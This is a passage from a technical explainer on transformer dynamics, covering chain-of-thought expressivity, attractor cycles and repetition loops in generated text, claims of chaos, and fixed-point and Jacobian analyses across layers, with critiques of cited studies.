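|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the five-ball problem |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that transformers can do everything in the last two rows assumes idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization step. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions. Counting the possible chains explains the second row. For an input of length 1,024, log₂ n is 10, and ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With 1,024 written tokens, there are far too many chains to check this way.

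Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, beyond about n steps, raising the number of steps from r to r^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable for any positive ε, so n^1.01 steps can solve strictly more problems than n steps. Earlier simulations gave a separation only between r and r⁹ steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a path-following task that a single layer can solve by writing out the path. Under the same conjecture about TC⁰, no fixed depth can solve this task in one step.

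### Whether trained models use the text

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not whether trained models rely on the text they write. He and colleagues tested this on small models that used a chain of thought to solve lists of up to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among the 60 possible answers (1.7%).

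Models trained to write only every second, third or k-th running result all stayed at chance. Depth is unlikely to be the reason when k is small, because the four-layer models could track about 30 permutations in one pass. Training probably failed to find a solution that exists.

On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. Sentence order matters while the model is writing the chain, but once the chain is complete, the model often needs only to find the sentence that states the answer.

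Some current models can carry a state through very long texts, but many still fail. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave ten models lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people and told them not to use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five 1,000-swap lists, while five other models solved at most one. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 per swap at every length. This is consistent with the theory's linear number of steps. Each length had only five lists, so small differences between models mean little.

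A model can fail without a chain of thought for reasons other than the depth limit. On a related task, Qwen3.8-27B composed two permutations correctly in 3 of 100 cases when it answered directly, and in 96 when it wrote out its steps. Even a two-layer network can compose two permutations. Lee found that the model typically copied the last permutation as its answer.

### Context in, token out

The generation loop can be written as

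c(t+1) = c(t) followed by a token drawn from p( · | c(t))

where c(t) is the text so far and p is the model's distribution over next tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal describe an intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state. By the definition used for recurrent networks, the state is the entire text, because the model can attend to any part of it. The key-value cache, as before, adds no information.

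This state differs from that of a recurrent network in three ways. First, the text, like the cache, grows at every step, so it has no fixed point. We can instead look for repetition in the new text, or assume that the model reads only the last K tokens. A window of K copies of one token is then a fixed point if the model always generates that token next, and a repeating phrase is a cycle.

Second, text is discrete. Its smallest possible change is one token, so the loop has no Jacobian. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text is the same whether that token has a probability of 0.55 or 0.60. Choosing a token therefore rounds away small errors, much as the attractors of a flip-flop network do between pulses. A wrong token, however, becomes part of the state. In a flip-flop, the next write erases an error, but a swap always maps different arrangements to different arrangements,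 so an error in the five-ball problem survives every later swap. Lee saw this in a system that kept the arrangement in an external program. The system misread one event, the 278th of 43,687, and the stored arrangement was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there on.

Third, the next token is usually chosen at random. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward pass is deterministic and that randomness enters only when the program chooses a token. The same text can therefore have many continuations, but the probabilities of all possible texts still evolve by a fixed rule. If the model reads only the last K tokens, generation is a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one.

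The counterpart of a fixed point is then a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that one more step leaves unchanged. Suppose a text switches from English to French with probability 0.01 per token, and back with probability 0.03. In the long run it is in English 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.01 equals 0.25 × 0.03. Each token multiplies any departure from those proportions by 0.96, an eigenvalue that gives a time constant of about 24 tokens. Linear analysis therefore applies exactly to the probabilities, though not to the text.

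The process has a unique stationary distribution, and approaches it from every prompt, if the window is finite, the text never ends, and every token always has some chance of being drawn. Strictly speaking, such a model has only one basin. The apparent separate basins are regions that the text takes a long time to leave, possibly far longer than any real run.

A text can also become trapped in an *absorbing set*, a set of states that the process can enter but not leave. The simplest example is a text that has ended. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) mentions work by Kim and colleagues (2025) that treats a chain of thought as a Markov chain of reasoning steps and asks how long it takes to reach the answer. A repeating phrase can also be absorbing if the program excludes unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the program keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it needs to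 reach a total probability of 0.9. Once every token in the phrase has a probability above 0.9, the program can't draw any other token, and the phrase repeats until the program stops generating text.

### Feeding back a vector

The rounding disappears if the model feeds back a vector instead of a token. In *continuous chain of thought*, which He and colleagues attribute to Hao and colleagues (2025), the model uses a hidden vector in place of the next token's embedding and writes nothing until it is ready to answer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits.

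This loop is closer to a recurrent network. It is deterministic, and the Jacobian of each new vector with respect to the previous one exists. Small errors can persist or grow from step to step because nothing rounds them away. The cache still grows, but the vector could converge, and the cache would then fill with near-copies of it. If Yona and colleagues' result on repeated tokens also holds for repeated vectors, the prompt would gradually lose its influence, and the limit would have to be a vector that the network returns when given only that vector as input.

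A model that feeds back vectors still needs many steps. He and colleagues prove that with any constant number of steps, the model stays within the limits of a shallow circuit. The same holds for looped transformers that repeat a block of layers a constant number of times.

### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

Some uses of language models discard the old text at each round, so it doesn't accumulate. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each round applies the same instruction to only the latest version, so the text can return to an earlier state.

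The versions tended to alternate between two forms. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the US Senate's filibuster began "In this way" in round 7, "In this manner" in round 8 and "In this way" again in round 9. Wang and colleagues measured this with

τ = 1 − the average of d(T_i, T_(i−2)) over rounds 3 to 15

where T_i is the version after round i and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An exact two-step cycle has τ = 1. On 1,000 English sentences, the scores were:

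| Model | τ |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone does not establish a cycle. The stronger evidence of a cycle is that each version resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it. Most of these cycles are approximate, since a τ of 0.71 means an average edit distance of 0.29 between versions two rounds apart.

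The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and the model assigns high probability to text it wrote itself. Over the rounds, the model came to predict the previous version from the new one almost as easily as the new one from the previous. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the prompt also included the previous version and the new one had to differ from both, the cycle had three steps.

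The two-step pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four prompts or rotated among four models. It also persisted when they raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random, until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. When they edited 5% of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73, a drop no larger than the edits themselves, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62.

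The setup favors cycles because in each round the program sampled ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness. Choosing among the samples at random reduced the periodicity. The cycles therefore depend on both the model and the selection rule. Similar patterns appear in conversations between models, and these too may depend partly on how the text is sampled.

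### Repetition loops

A loop can strengthen itself when the old text stays in the context. Xu and colleagues (2022), cited by Wang and colleagues, found that language models tend to repeat earlier sentences and that each repetition reinforces the tendency. If the chance of leaving a phrase is 1% per token, leaving takes 100 tokens on average, but if further copies lower the chance to 0.01%, it takes 10,000. Under top-p sampling, the same trend can push the phrase past the threshold at which leaving becomes impossible. The loop therefore becomes harder to leave as the context grows, whereas a recurrent network's basins stay the same as long as its input does.

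A reasoning model can fail to finish without being in such a loop. In Lee's test, Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer on every list of 1,000 swaps, both with random sampling and with the most likely token at each step. Sonnet needed nearly 28,000 tokens for the same lists, so a model that used slightly more tokens would have reached the limit while still making steady progress. Identifying a loop requires finding the repeated text and checking that the model returns to it after a small edit.

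### Is a chain of thought chaotic?

Some researchers see signs of chaos, the opposite extreme from repetition. A chaotic system stays within a bounded region without ever repeating, and the distance between two nearby states grows on average like e^(λt), with a positive *Lyapunov exponent* λ. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They always chose the most likely token to make the model deterministic.

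Jaca and colleagues first added a random vector of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of the prompt and compared the run with others that started nearby. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated abruptly. Exponential curves generally fitted the growth in distance poorly. The researchers therefore also recorded the number of tokens before the first difference, and they acknowledge that they could not estimate a Lyapunov exponent robustly.

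Nearby states can separate suddenly without chaos. For example, a system that moves from h to 0.5h + 0.5 if h is at least zero, and to 0.5h − 0.5 otherwise, is a one-bit memory with two stable fixed points. It converges to 1 from 0.001 and to −1 from −0.001. The distance between these two states jumps from 0.002 to about 1 in a single step, although the slope is 0.5 everywhere except at the border, h = 0. Two nearly tied tokens create the same kind of border, so the jumps show that the model is sensitive near ties. Chaos would require nearby states to keep separating throughout the run. Rounding also complicates the result, because the paper reports a noise floor of about 0.0005 from 16-bit arithmetic, which is as large as the perturbations.

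In a second experiment, each token could attend only to the last w tokens. With w = 1 the perturbation could not spread, and with very small windows the runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows they never diverged, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed. With large windows they diverged late. This shows that attention carries the perturbation forward, which would happen whether or not the model was chaotic.

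The third test used *recurrence plots*, which mark every pair of times at which the hidden states are close. The threshold was set so that 3% or 5% of pairs counted as close. At the last layer the plots contained many short diagonal lines. Each line marks two stretches of the run that stay similar for a while and then diverge, as in the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. But numbered lists produced stripes, and changes of topic produced blocks, so the plots partly reflect the structure of the text. Human writing also returns to earlier phrases and topics, so running it through the same model would show how much of the pattern comes from the generation loop.

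The last measurement was the *correlation dimension*. The states have dimension D if the number of pairs closer than ε grows like ε^D for small ε. Chaotic attractors often have a D that is not a whole number. States at the first layer resembled random vectors, while those at the last layer scaled as a low-dimensional set would. However, a run of 3,000 tokens has only about 4.5 million pairs of states. The number of pairs changes by a factor of 10^D over a tenfold range of distances, so a run of this length cannot show the scaling over that range if D is above about 6.7. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence of a low-dimensional attractor. Jaca and colleagues treat the dimension as an indicator of structure, not as a precise value. When they sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6 instead of always taking the most likely one, the states at the last layer no longer scaled this way.

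## Treating a transformer's layers as steps in time

Attractors are hard to define in generated text because the text keeps growing and consists of discrete symbols. Across a transformer's layers, the state is continuous and stays the same size, so researchers have treated depth as time and looked for attractors there. The remaining obstacle is that each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step.

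### Layers as Euler steps

Each half of a transformer layer changes the residual stream from x to x + f(x). Euler's method for solving differential equations uses the same kind of update. If dx/ds = f(x), it adds h·f(x) to x for each step of length h. For example, if dx/ds = −x, a state that starts at 1 should reach 0.368 at time 1. Two Euler steps give 0.25, ten give 0.349 and a hundred give 0.366.

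Lu, Li and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to transformers in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*. They treated tokens as particles and layers as moments in time. Attention supplies the part of each particle's motion that depends on the other particles, and the MLP supplies the rest.

The analogy needs steps that shrink as layers are added and layer functions that change smoothly with depth. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks with N layers of the form

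x(n+1) = x(n) + (1/N) f(x(n), θ(n))

where θ(n) holds the weights of layer n. They compared such a network with a differential equation whose velocity matches f at every layer and varies smoothly in between. The gap between the two is at most

C(e^L − 1) / (2NL)

where L limits how much the velocity can differ between nearby states, and C is the largest acceleration along the way. Part of that acceleration comes from the change in the layer function itself. If neighboring layers differ by a fixed amount, the change takes place within a depth of 1/N, so C grows like N and cancels the N below the line. Adding layers then doesn't shrink the bound.

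In one example from Sander and colleagues, each of the network's N layers has a single weight θ, alternately 1 and −1, and f = θ². Each layer adds 1/N, so the network adds 1 in total. A differential equation whose weight changes linearly between 1 and −1 adds only 1/3, because the weight passes through zero between layers. The gap is 2/3 at any depth. Interpolating the layers' outputs instead of their weights closes the gap here, but Sander and colleagues give another example in which it does not.

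Training provably preserves smoothness if every layer is linear, the initial loss is small and neighboring layers start with similar weights. Running Euler steps backwards from the output can save memory by recovering each layer's state. This works in theory if the network is deep enough, but training failed when the method was tried on an ordinary 101-layer image network.

Standard transformers do not scale their updates by 1/N, and trained ones meet the two conditions only in part. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Entries of the residual stream had correlations above 0.8 from one half-layer to the next, even in the earliest layers. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that a linear map relates the states of adjacent layers almost perfectly. However, these findings compare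 states, not layer functions. The vectors x and x + f(x) are similar whenever f(x) is small compared with x, even if the next layer's function is quite different from f. In Llama, the distance the vector moved per step also grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model.

A more direct test is to let the MLP read the stream before attention adds to it, instead of after as usual. If both updates are proportional to a small step size h, this changes the result only by an amount proportional to h². Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, made this change in selected layers. In GPT-2-large, changing the 18 layers with the least sensitive MLPs raised the loss by 0.02, while changing four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, changing the eight least sensitive raised it by 0.009, while changing four of the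 most sensitive raised it by 0.71. So only some layers behave like small steps in this respect.

### Why a fixed point of one layer is not enough

Even if each layer took only a small step, different layers could still apply different updates. Suppose layer one moves the state x halfway to 1, and layer two moves it halfway to 3. Then x = 1 is a fixed point of layer one, but layer two moves it to 2.

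Together the two layers turn x into 0.25x + 1.75, which has a fixed point at 7/3. That point matters only if the model applies the pair repeatedly, as a looped transformer would.

Perturbations still fade in this example. Starting states of 0 and 4 become 0.5 and 2.5 after layer one, then 1.75 and 2.75 after layer two. The distance between them falls from 4 to 1 because it is multiplied by the product of the two layers' slopes, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For vectors, the product of the layers' Jacobians replaces the product of slopes. When two runs converge, they show *contraction*, which is weaker than an attractor because the path they converge to may itself keep moving. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), for instance, reports "attractor basins" based on geometric measures of convergence, which cannot distinguish contraction from an attractor.

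The word "basin" also needs a new definition when the number of layers is finite. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, use it for a set of states that lead to the same output, or nearly the same output distribution. They stress that these are not basins in the usual sense, because the map depends on the layer and the depth is finite. The states in such a basin don't have to move closer together. If ten layers each double x and the output is the sign of the result, the positive and negative numbers form two basins, but the states within each basin move apart.

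### What happens if every layer is the same

Mathematicians can prove that attractors exist across layers if all the layers share their weights. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, study tokens that move according to

dx_i/dt = Σ_j P_ij V x_j

where P_ij is the softmax attention that token i gives to token j, and V is the value matrix. Their model has one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalization, and t runs to infinity. Token vectors in it usually grow exponentially, so most of the theorems describe rescaled tokens, e^(−tV)x_i. With suitable query and key matrices, the outcome depends on V:

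- If V is the identity matrix, then from almost any start the rescaled tokens converge to the corners of a convex polytope, which has far fewer corners than there are tokens.
- If V has a single largest eigenvalue and it is positive, they approach at most three parallel hyperplanes.
- If V is minus the identity, the original tokens all collapse to zero.

At least one real model, ALBERT, does share its weights across layers.

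If normalization keeps every token's vector at length 1, only its direction can change. For this case, *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) proves that all tokens converge to a single direction under a range of conditions. A language model that reached that state could no longer distinguish its tokens. The proofs apply to special weight matrices, and convergence may take a very long time. In simulations, the tokens first stayed in several clusters for a long period. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) calls these long-lived arrangements metastable. A model with 32 layers could reach its last layer while its tokens were still in several clusters, so what looks like an attractor in a finite model may be a slow transient.

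Models that generate text use causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token attends only to itself, so its movement depends only on the value matrix V, and its direction converges to V's leading eigenvector or the opposite direction. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that, when V has distinct positive eigenvalues, every later token almost always converges to one of these two directions. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves this with a counterexample that has two tokens in a plane.

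In Yi's example, V multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, and the first token rests at (1, 0). The second token can rest at (−0.8, 0.6). With Yi's choice of queries and keys, it gives a weight of 1/3 to the first token and 2/3 to itself there, so its attention output is

1/3 × (8, 0) + 2/3 × (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This update is exactly twice the token's position, (−0.8, 0.6), so it changes only the token's length, which normalization restores. The eigenvalues at this arrangement are −5 and about −1.76, both negative, so it is an attractor in continuous time. The second token ended up off the axis in this way in 38% of 20,000 simulations from random directions. Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three clusters. So where tokens gather, and in how many groups, depends on the queries and keys as well as on V.

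These settings are very different from a trained language model. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) simulates 5,000 blocks with shared weights in two dimensions, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with separate weights in 4,096 dimensions. Without shared weights, the outcome can change. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer random weights, as in a model before training. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the randomness prevents a collapse to one cluster, and two tokens can end up pointing in opposite directions.

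MLPs also change the outcome. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the spread of token directions in trained models as 1 minus the squared length of their average, which is zero if all tokens point the same way. Attention often lowered the spread, and the MLP often raised it again. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) finds evidence in three language models that the MLP outweighs attention in some regions of the state space. The theorems show what repeated attention can do, but they don't predict where a trained model's tokens will end up.

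### Decoding the intermediate layers

Another argument for treating layers as repeated steps is that a model's prediction often seems to improve gradually from layer to layer. Because every layer adds to the same stream, researchers can apply the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate layer's vector to get probabilities for the next token. This method is called the *logit lens*, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, credits to a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. The *tuned lens* first passes the vector through a linear map, trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output. On the *iterative refinement* view, each layer makes a small correction to this running prediction.

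Converging predictions do not show that the state has reached a fixed point. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output by construction, so the sequence of predictions must end at that output. Different states can also give the same prediction. If the vector doubled in length at every layer, for example, the prediction would stay the same because normalization removes the length. The tuned lens has the further weakness that its maps are trained to match the final output, so they may use information in the vector that the model has not yet used.

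Evidence suggests that a transformer's layers do different jobs. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) summarizes research in which early layers group tokens by surface form, middle layers represent content with less dependence on the wording, and late layers prepare the next token. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites a finding that linear classifiers trained on the residual stream improve quickly over the first half of a model and only slightly over the second. If so, a single repeated map approximates the whole stack poorly, although it might describe a stretch of similar layers.

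Many layers also seem to contribute little. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* cites two 2025 papers that removed many layers from language models with little loss. However, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports one model that, unlike the others it examined, appeared to use all its layers. Layers might be removable because the state is near a fixed point, or because each layer makes a small correction of its own. Repeating a layer would be a better test for a fixed point than removing it, because a state at a fixed point does not change however many times the layer is repeated.

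Nishikawa and colleagues looked for the depth at which a token no longer needs its context. In a GPT-style model, they suppressed the information that attention brought in from other tokens, from a chosen layer onwards. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later, though the pattern differed from token to token. They suggest that attention first selects a region associated with an output and that MLPs then refine the state within it. However, part of the trend is automatic, because a later start leaves fewer layers to suppress.

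### Searching for attractors across layers

Researchers have reported attractor-like behavior, saddles, a fixed point and oscillation in transformers. These reports are about different objects, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether Llama 3.1 8B corrects a disturbed state. They recorded the last token's vector before every attention and MLP step for 1,000 texts, and found the two directions in which the vectors varied most. Then they ran the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." They replaced the vector at a chosen layer with one from a grid of points in the plane of those two directions, let the model continue, and followed the new path over the next 12 steps.

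Vectors replaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned best towards the original path. Those replaced at layer 0 often ended up far away, and those replaced at layer 31 did even worse, though they had almost no steps left in which to recover. Yet Fernando and Guitchounts describe the attractor-like behavior as a feature of the lower layers. Their conference paper also conflicts with these results on layer 0 and the layers after 7. In it, they report a return at layers 0 and 7 but not at later ones, and call the result preliminary.

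Even a clear return would only show contraction towards a moving path, for one prompt and in two of 4,096 dimensions. The replacement vectors are also unnatural, because they have average values in every direction outside the plane. The state sped up, but it would have slowed down if it were settling at a fixed point.

Other experiments give better evidence of contraction. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), researchers added a vector to the residual stream and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs rose back towards 1, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. The decay is stronger evidence, because cosine similarity can rise just from growth in the stream. For example, adding a perturbation of length 5 at right angles to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.89 between the original and perturbed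 vectors. If the original vector grows to length 50 and the perturbation stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.995. A component added to the residual stream stays there until later layers cancel it, so its decay shows that those layers are cancelling it. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds that later layers partly repair changes to a few directions linked to prediction.

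The closest counterpart to Sussillo and Barak's method is a search by Mudarisov and colleagues for *critical directions*. A direction u is critical if the combined update Vu + Φ(u) is parallel to u, so that it changes the vector's length without turning it. Here Φ is the MLP, and Vu stands in for attention under the assumption that all the tokens point the same way. Across two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, they found 111 candidates and classed 91 as saddle-like, 11 as repelling and 9 as attractors. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 140 candidates, with 116 saddle-like, 16 repelling and 8 attracting.

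Most of the fixed points in Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network were also saddles, and they explained how the network switched between memories. That explanation relied on the network applying the same map many times, whereas each transformer layer updates the state once and passes it to a different layer. The transformer's candidate fixed points are also approximate, because Mudarisov and colleagues accepted any direction at which the sideways part was at most 5% of the update. They warn that labels for such points describe local linear behavior, not the stability of an equilibrium.

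The count also doesn't measure how much of the state space each attractor draws in, since a single attractor can have an enormous basin however many saddles there are. Finding mostly saddles is also unsurprising in a space with many dimensions. In the smallest GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, an attractor needs all 767 sideways eigenvalues to have negative real parts. The search therefore supports a claim about the local shape of a simplified update, but not about where a full pass ends.

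Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, trained six-layer networks, with and without attention, on artificial sequences of 16 symbols. In the networks without attention, a measure of drift between successive layers fell almost to zero after one or two large changes, and they interpret this plateau as a fixed point. But the measure ignores rotation and uniform scaling, so the plateau shows only that the relative arrangement of the representations stopped changing. A fixed point requires the representations themselves to stop changing. If every layer doubled every vector, for example, the drift would be zero even though every nonzero vector changed. Their stability formula also raises a single matrix to the nth power, as if every layer applied the same map.

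Song, Li and colleagues (2026) find something similar in larger models in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They use two numbers to describe a document's token vectors at each layer. One measures how easily the document can be distinguished from others, and the other measures how many directions its tokens vary in. Eight trained models entered the same small region, typically within the first 11% of their depth, and stayed there. Most of 156 runs with random weights drifted elsewhere. An equation fitted to the two numbers has a stable fixed point for the trained models and a saddle for the untrained ones.

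The fit assumes that the next step depends on the current values and the previous step, but not on the layer. The results are good evidence that training makes the two statistics settle, but both statistics ignore rotation and scale, so the vectors themselves can keep changing.

The best-known report of oscillation, Anderson's *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), measures it across tokens. Anderson took the final-layer vector at each token of more than 25,000 chains of thought from two Llama models and calculated how it changed from one token to the next. The cosine between successive changes averaged about −0.4 in every subject and at both model sizes, which Anderson attributes to attention and MLPs pushing in opposite directions.

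Unrelated vectors would give nearly the same figure. If a, b and c are independent random vectors with the same distribution, the changes b − a and c − b contain b with opposite signs, so in high dimensions their cosine is about −0.5. With a correlation of 0.2 between neighbors and 0.04 between vectors two tokens apart, the cosine is −0.4. We would therefore expect this measurement if each vector depended mostly on its own token, with no oscillation.

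Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each entry of the residual stream against its rate of change and counted an average of 10.7 turns over the 64 half-layers. They liken this rotation to unstable periodic orbits. But any sequence that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because a value increases while its rate of change is positive and decreases while that rate is negative. A periodic orbit, like a fixed point, also requires the same map to be applied at every step.

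## Linearizing transformer blocks with Jacobians

A transformer layer has a Jacobian whether or not it has a fixed point. Researchers can therefore linearize each layer at the activation a given text produces, and they have used these linearizations to describe models, read their intermediate steps and steer them. But much of the Jacobian's usefulness in recurrent networks depends on the fixed point.

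### What is lost away from a fixed point

Near any state x, a layer F obeys

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

At a fixed point x, F(x) = x, so we can measure the state relative to x, drop the constant term and apply the same J at the next step. We can't generally do this at an ordinary activation, where F(x) differs from x. For example, the rule 0.5h + 1 takes a state of 10 to 6, but multiplying 10 by the slope gives 5. Measured from the fixed point at 2, the same step goes from 8 to 4, which matches multiplying by the slope.

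Each layer has its own Jacobian, so after L layers the perturbation is J_L…J₂J₁δ, and the eigenvalues of the separate Jacobians do not determine whether it has grown. Let A have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let B have rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, and applying either one ten times shrinks any perturbation to 4% of its length or less. But AB has rows (4.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), and its eigenvalues are about 4.49 and 0.01. Applying B and A in turn, ten times each, can make a perturbation more than three million times longer.

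Both matrices are non-normal. A turns one unit of the second coordinate into two units of the first, and B does the reverse, so applying them in turn makes a perturbation grow as it moves between the two coordinates. Eigenvalues can also wrongly suggest growth. Two diagonal matrices with entries (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) each have an eigenvalue of 2, but their product shrinks every vector to a fifth of its length.

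If a model applied AB repeatedly, the eigenvalue 4.49 would describe its long-run behavior. When each layer acts only once, *singular values* are more useful. Every matrix sends some set of perpendicular directions to another perpendicular set, and its singular values are the factors by which it scales them. A has singular values 2.12 and 0.12, so it can more than double a perturbation in one step even though its eigenvalue is 0.5.

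### The spectra of three language models

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The Jacobians are exact, but for a simplified setting in which each layer received only the last token's vector, without the cached keys and values from earlier tokens. With only one token to attend to, softmax always gives it a weight of 1, so the queries and keys have no effect. In the full passage, the last token would also attend to earlier tokens, and a perturbation could change the attention weights.

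Fernando and Guitchounts found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian came in complex pairs, and they conclude that trained transformers route information through rotations. But a matrix of Llama's size filled with independent, normally distributed random numbers has on average about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so nearly 99% are complex too.

The change with depth is more informative. For each layer, they compared the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian stretches most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, which they describe as a shift from rotation towards symmetry. But a low overlap means that a layer reads from some directions and writes to others, which can happen without rotation, as in the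 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

Much of the shift comes from the skip connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged and so adds an identity matrix to each layer's Jacobian. The layer's update contributes the rest. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity, the overlap stayed below about 0.2 at every layer, while the norm of the update's Jacobian fell from 96% to 52% of the full Jacobian's norm. These figures suggest that late layers look symmetric because the identity makes up more of their Jacobians, although Fernando and Guitchounts write that this test rules out the skip connection as the explanation.

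They then multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and measured the *effective rank* of the product, which equals m if m singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for Llama's full product and 5.9 for Gemma's. OLMo's developers released checkpoints from before and after training, so the untrained checkpoint served as a control. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the low rank is mostly a result of training.

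Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive the whole model. This is too strong, because the figure is an effective rank, which weights each direction by the square of its singular value. If a matrix stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 999 unchanged, its effective rank is about 2.5, even though all 1,000 directions survive.

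To test whether non-normality causes the low rank, they wrote each average Jacobian in Schur form:

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

Q changes the coordinates without changing lengths, Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has entries only above the diagonal. The matrix A already has this form, with 0.5 twice on the diagonal of Λ and the 2 in N. Replacing the 2 with 0 keeps the eigenvalues but removes the temporary growth.

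| Model | Effective rank of the product | With N removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.9 | 39.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 55.5 | 314 |

Doubling N lowered Llama's figure to 2.5. Replacing N with random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216, so the arrangement of N matters as well as its size. In untrained OLMo, scaling N made little difference. Removing N returned trained OLMo nearly to its untrained level, but Llama and Gemma stayed at around 40, so non-normality only partly explains their figures.

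The test altered a product of matrices rather than a running model, so it does not show that the models need non-normality to predict text. The matrices were also averages over texts, and a product of averages can be misleading. If two layers have slopes of 0 and 2 in one text and 2 and 0 in another, a perturbation disappears in both texts, but the product of the average slopes is 1.

In Llama, the directions that one layer wrote to most strongly overlapped with the directions the next layer was most sensitive to about as much as chance would predict, so neighboring layers were not matched in the way that A and B are. This is also why a layer's complex eigenvalues have no obvious counterpart in the output. Sussillo and Barak could read the frequency of a sine wave from one pair of eigenvalues because their network kept rotating the state in the same plane. A transformer layer rotates a perturbation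 once, and the next layer rotates it in different planes.

### The detached Jacobian

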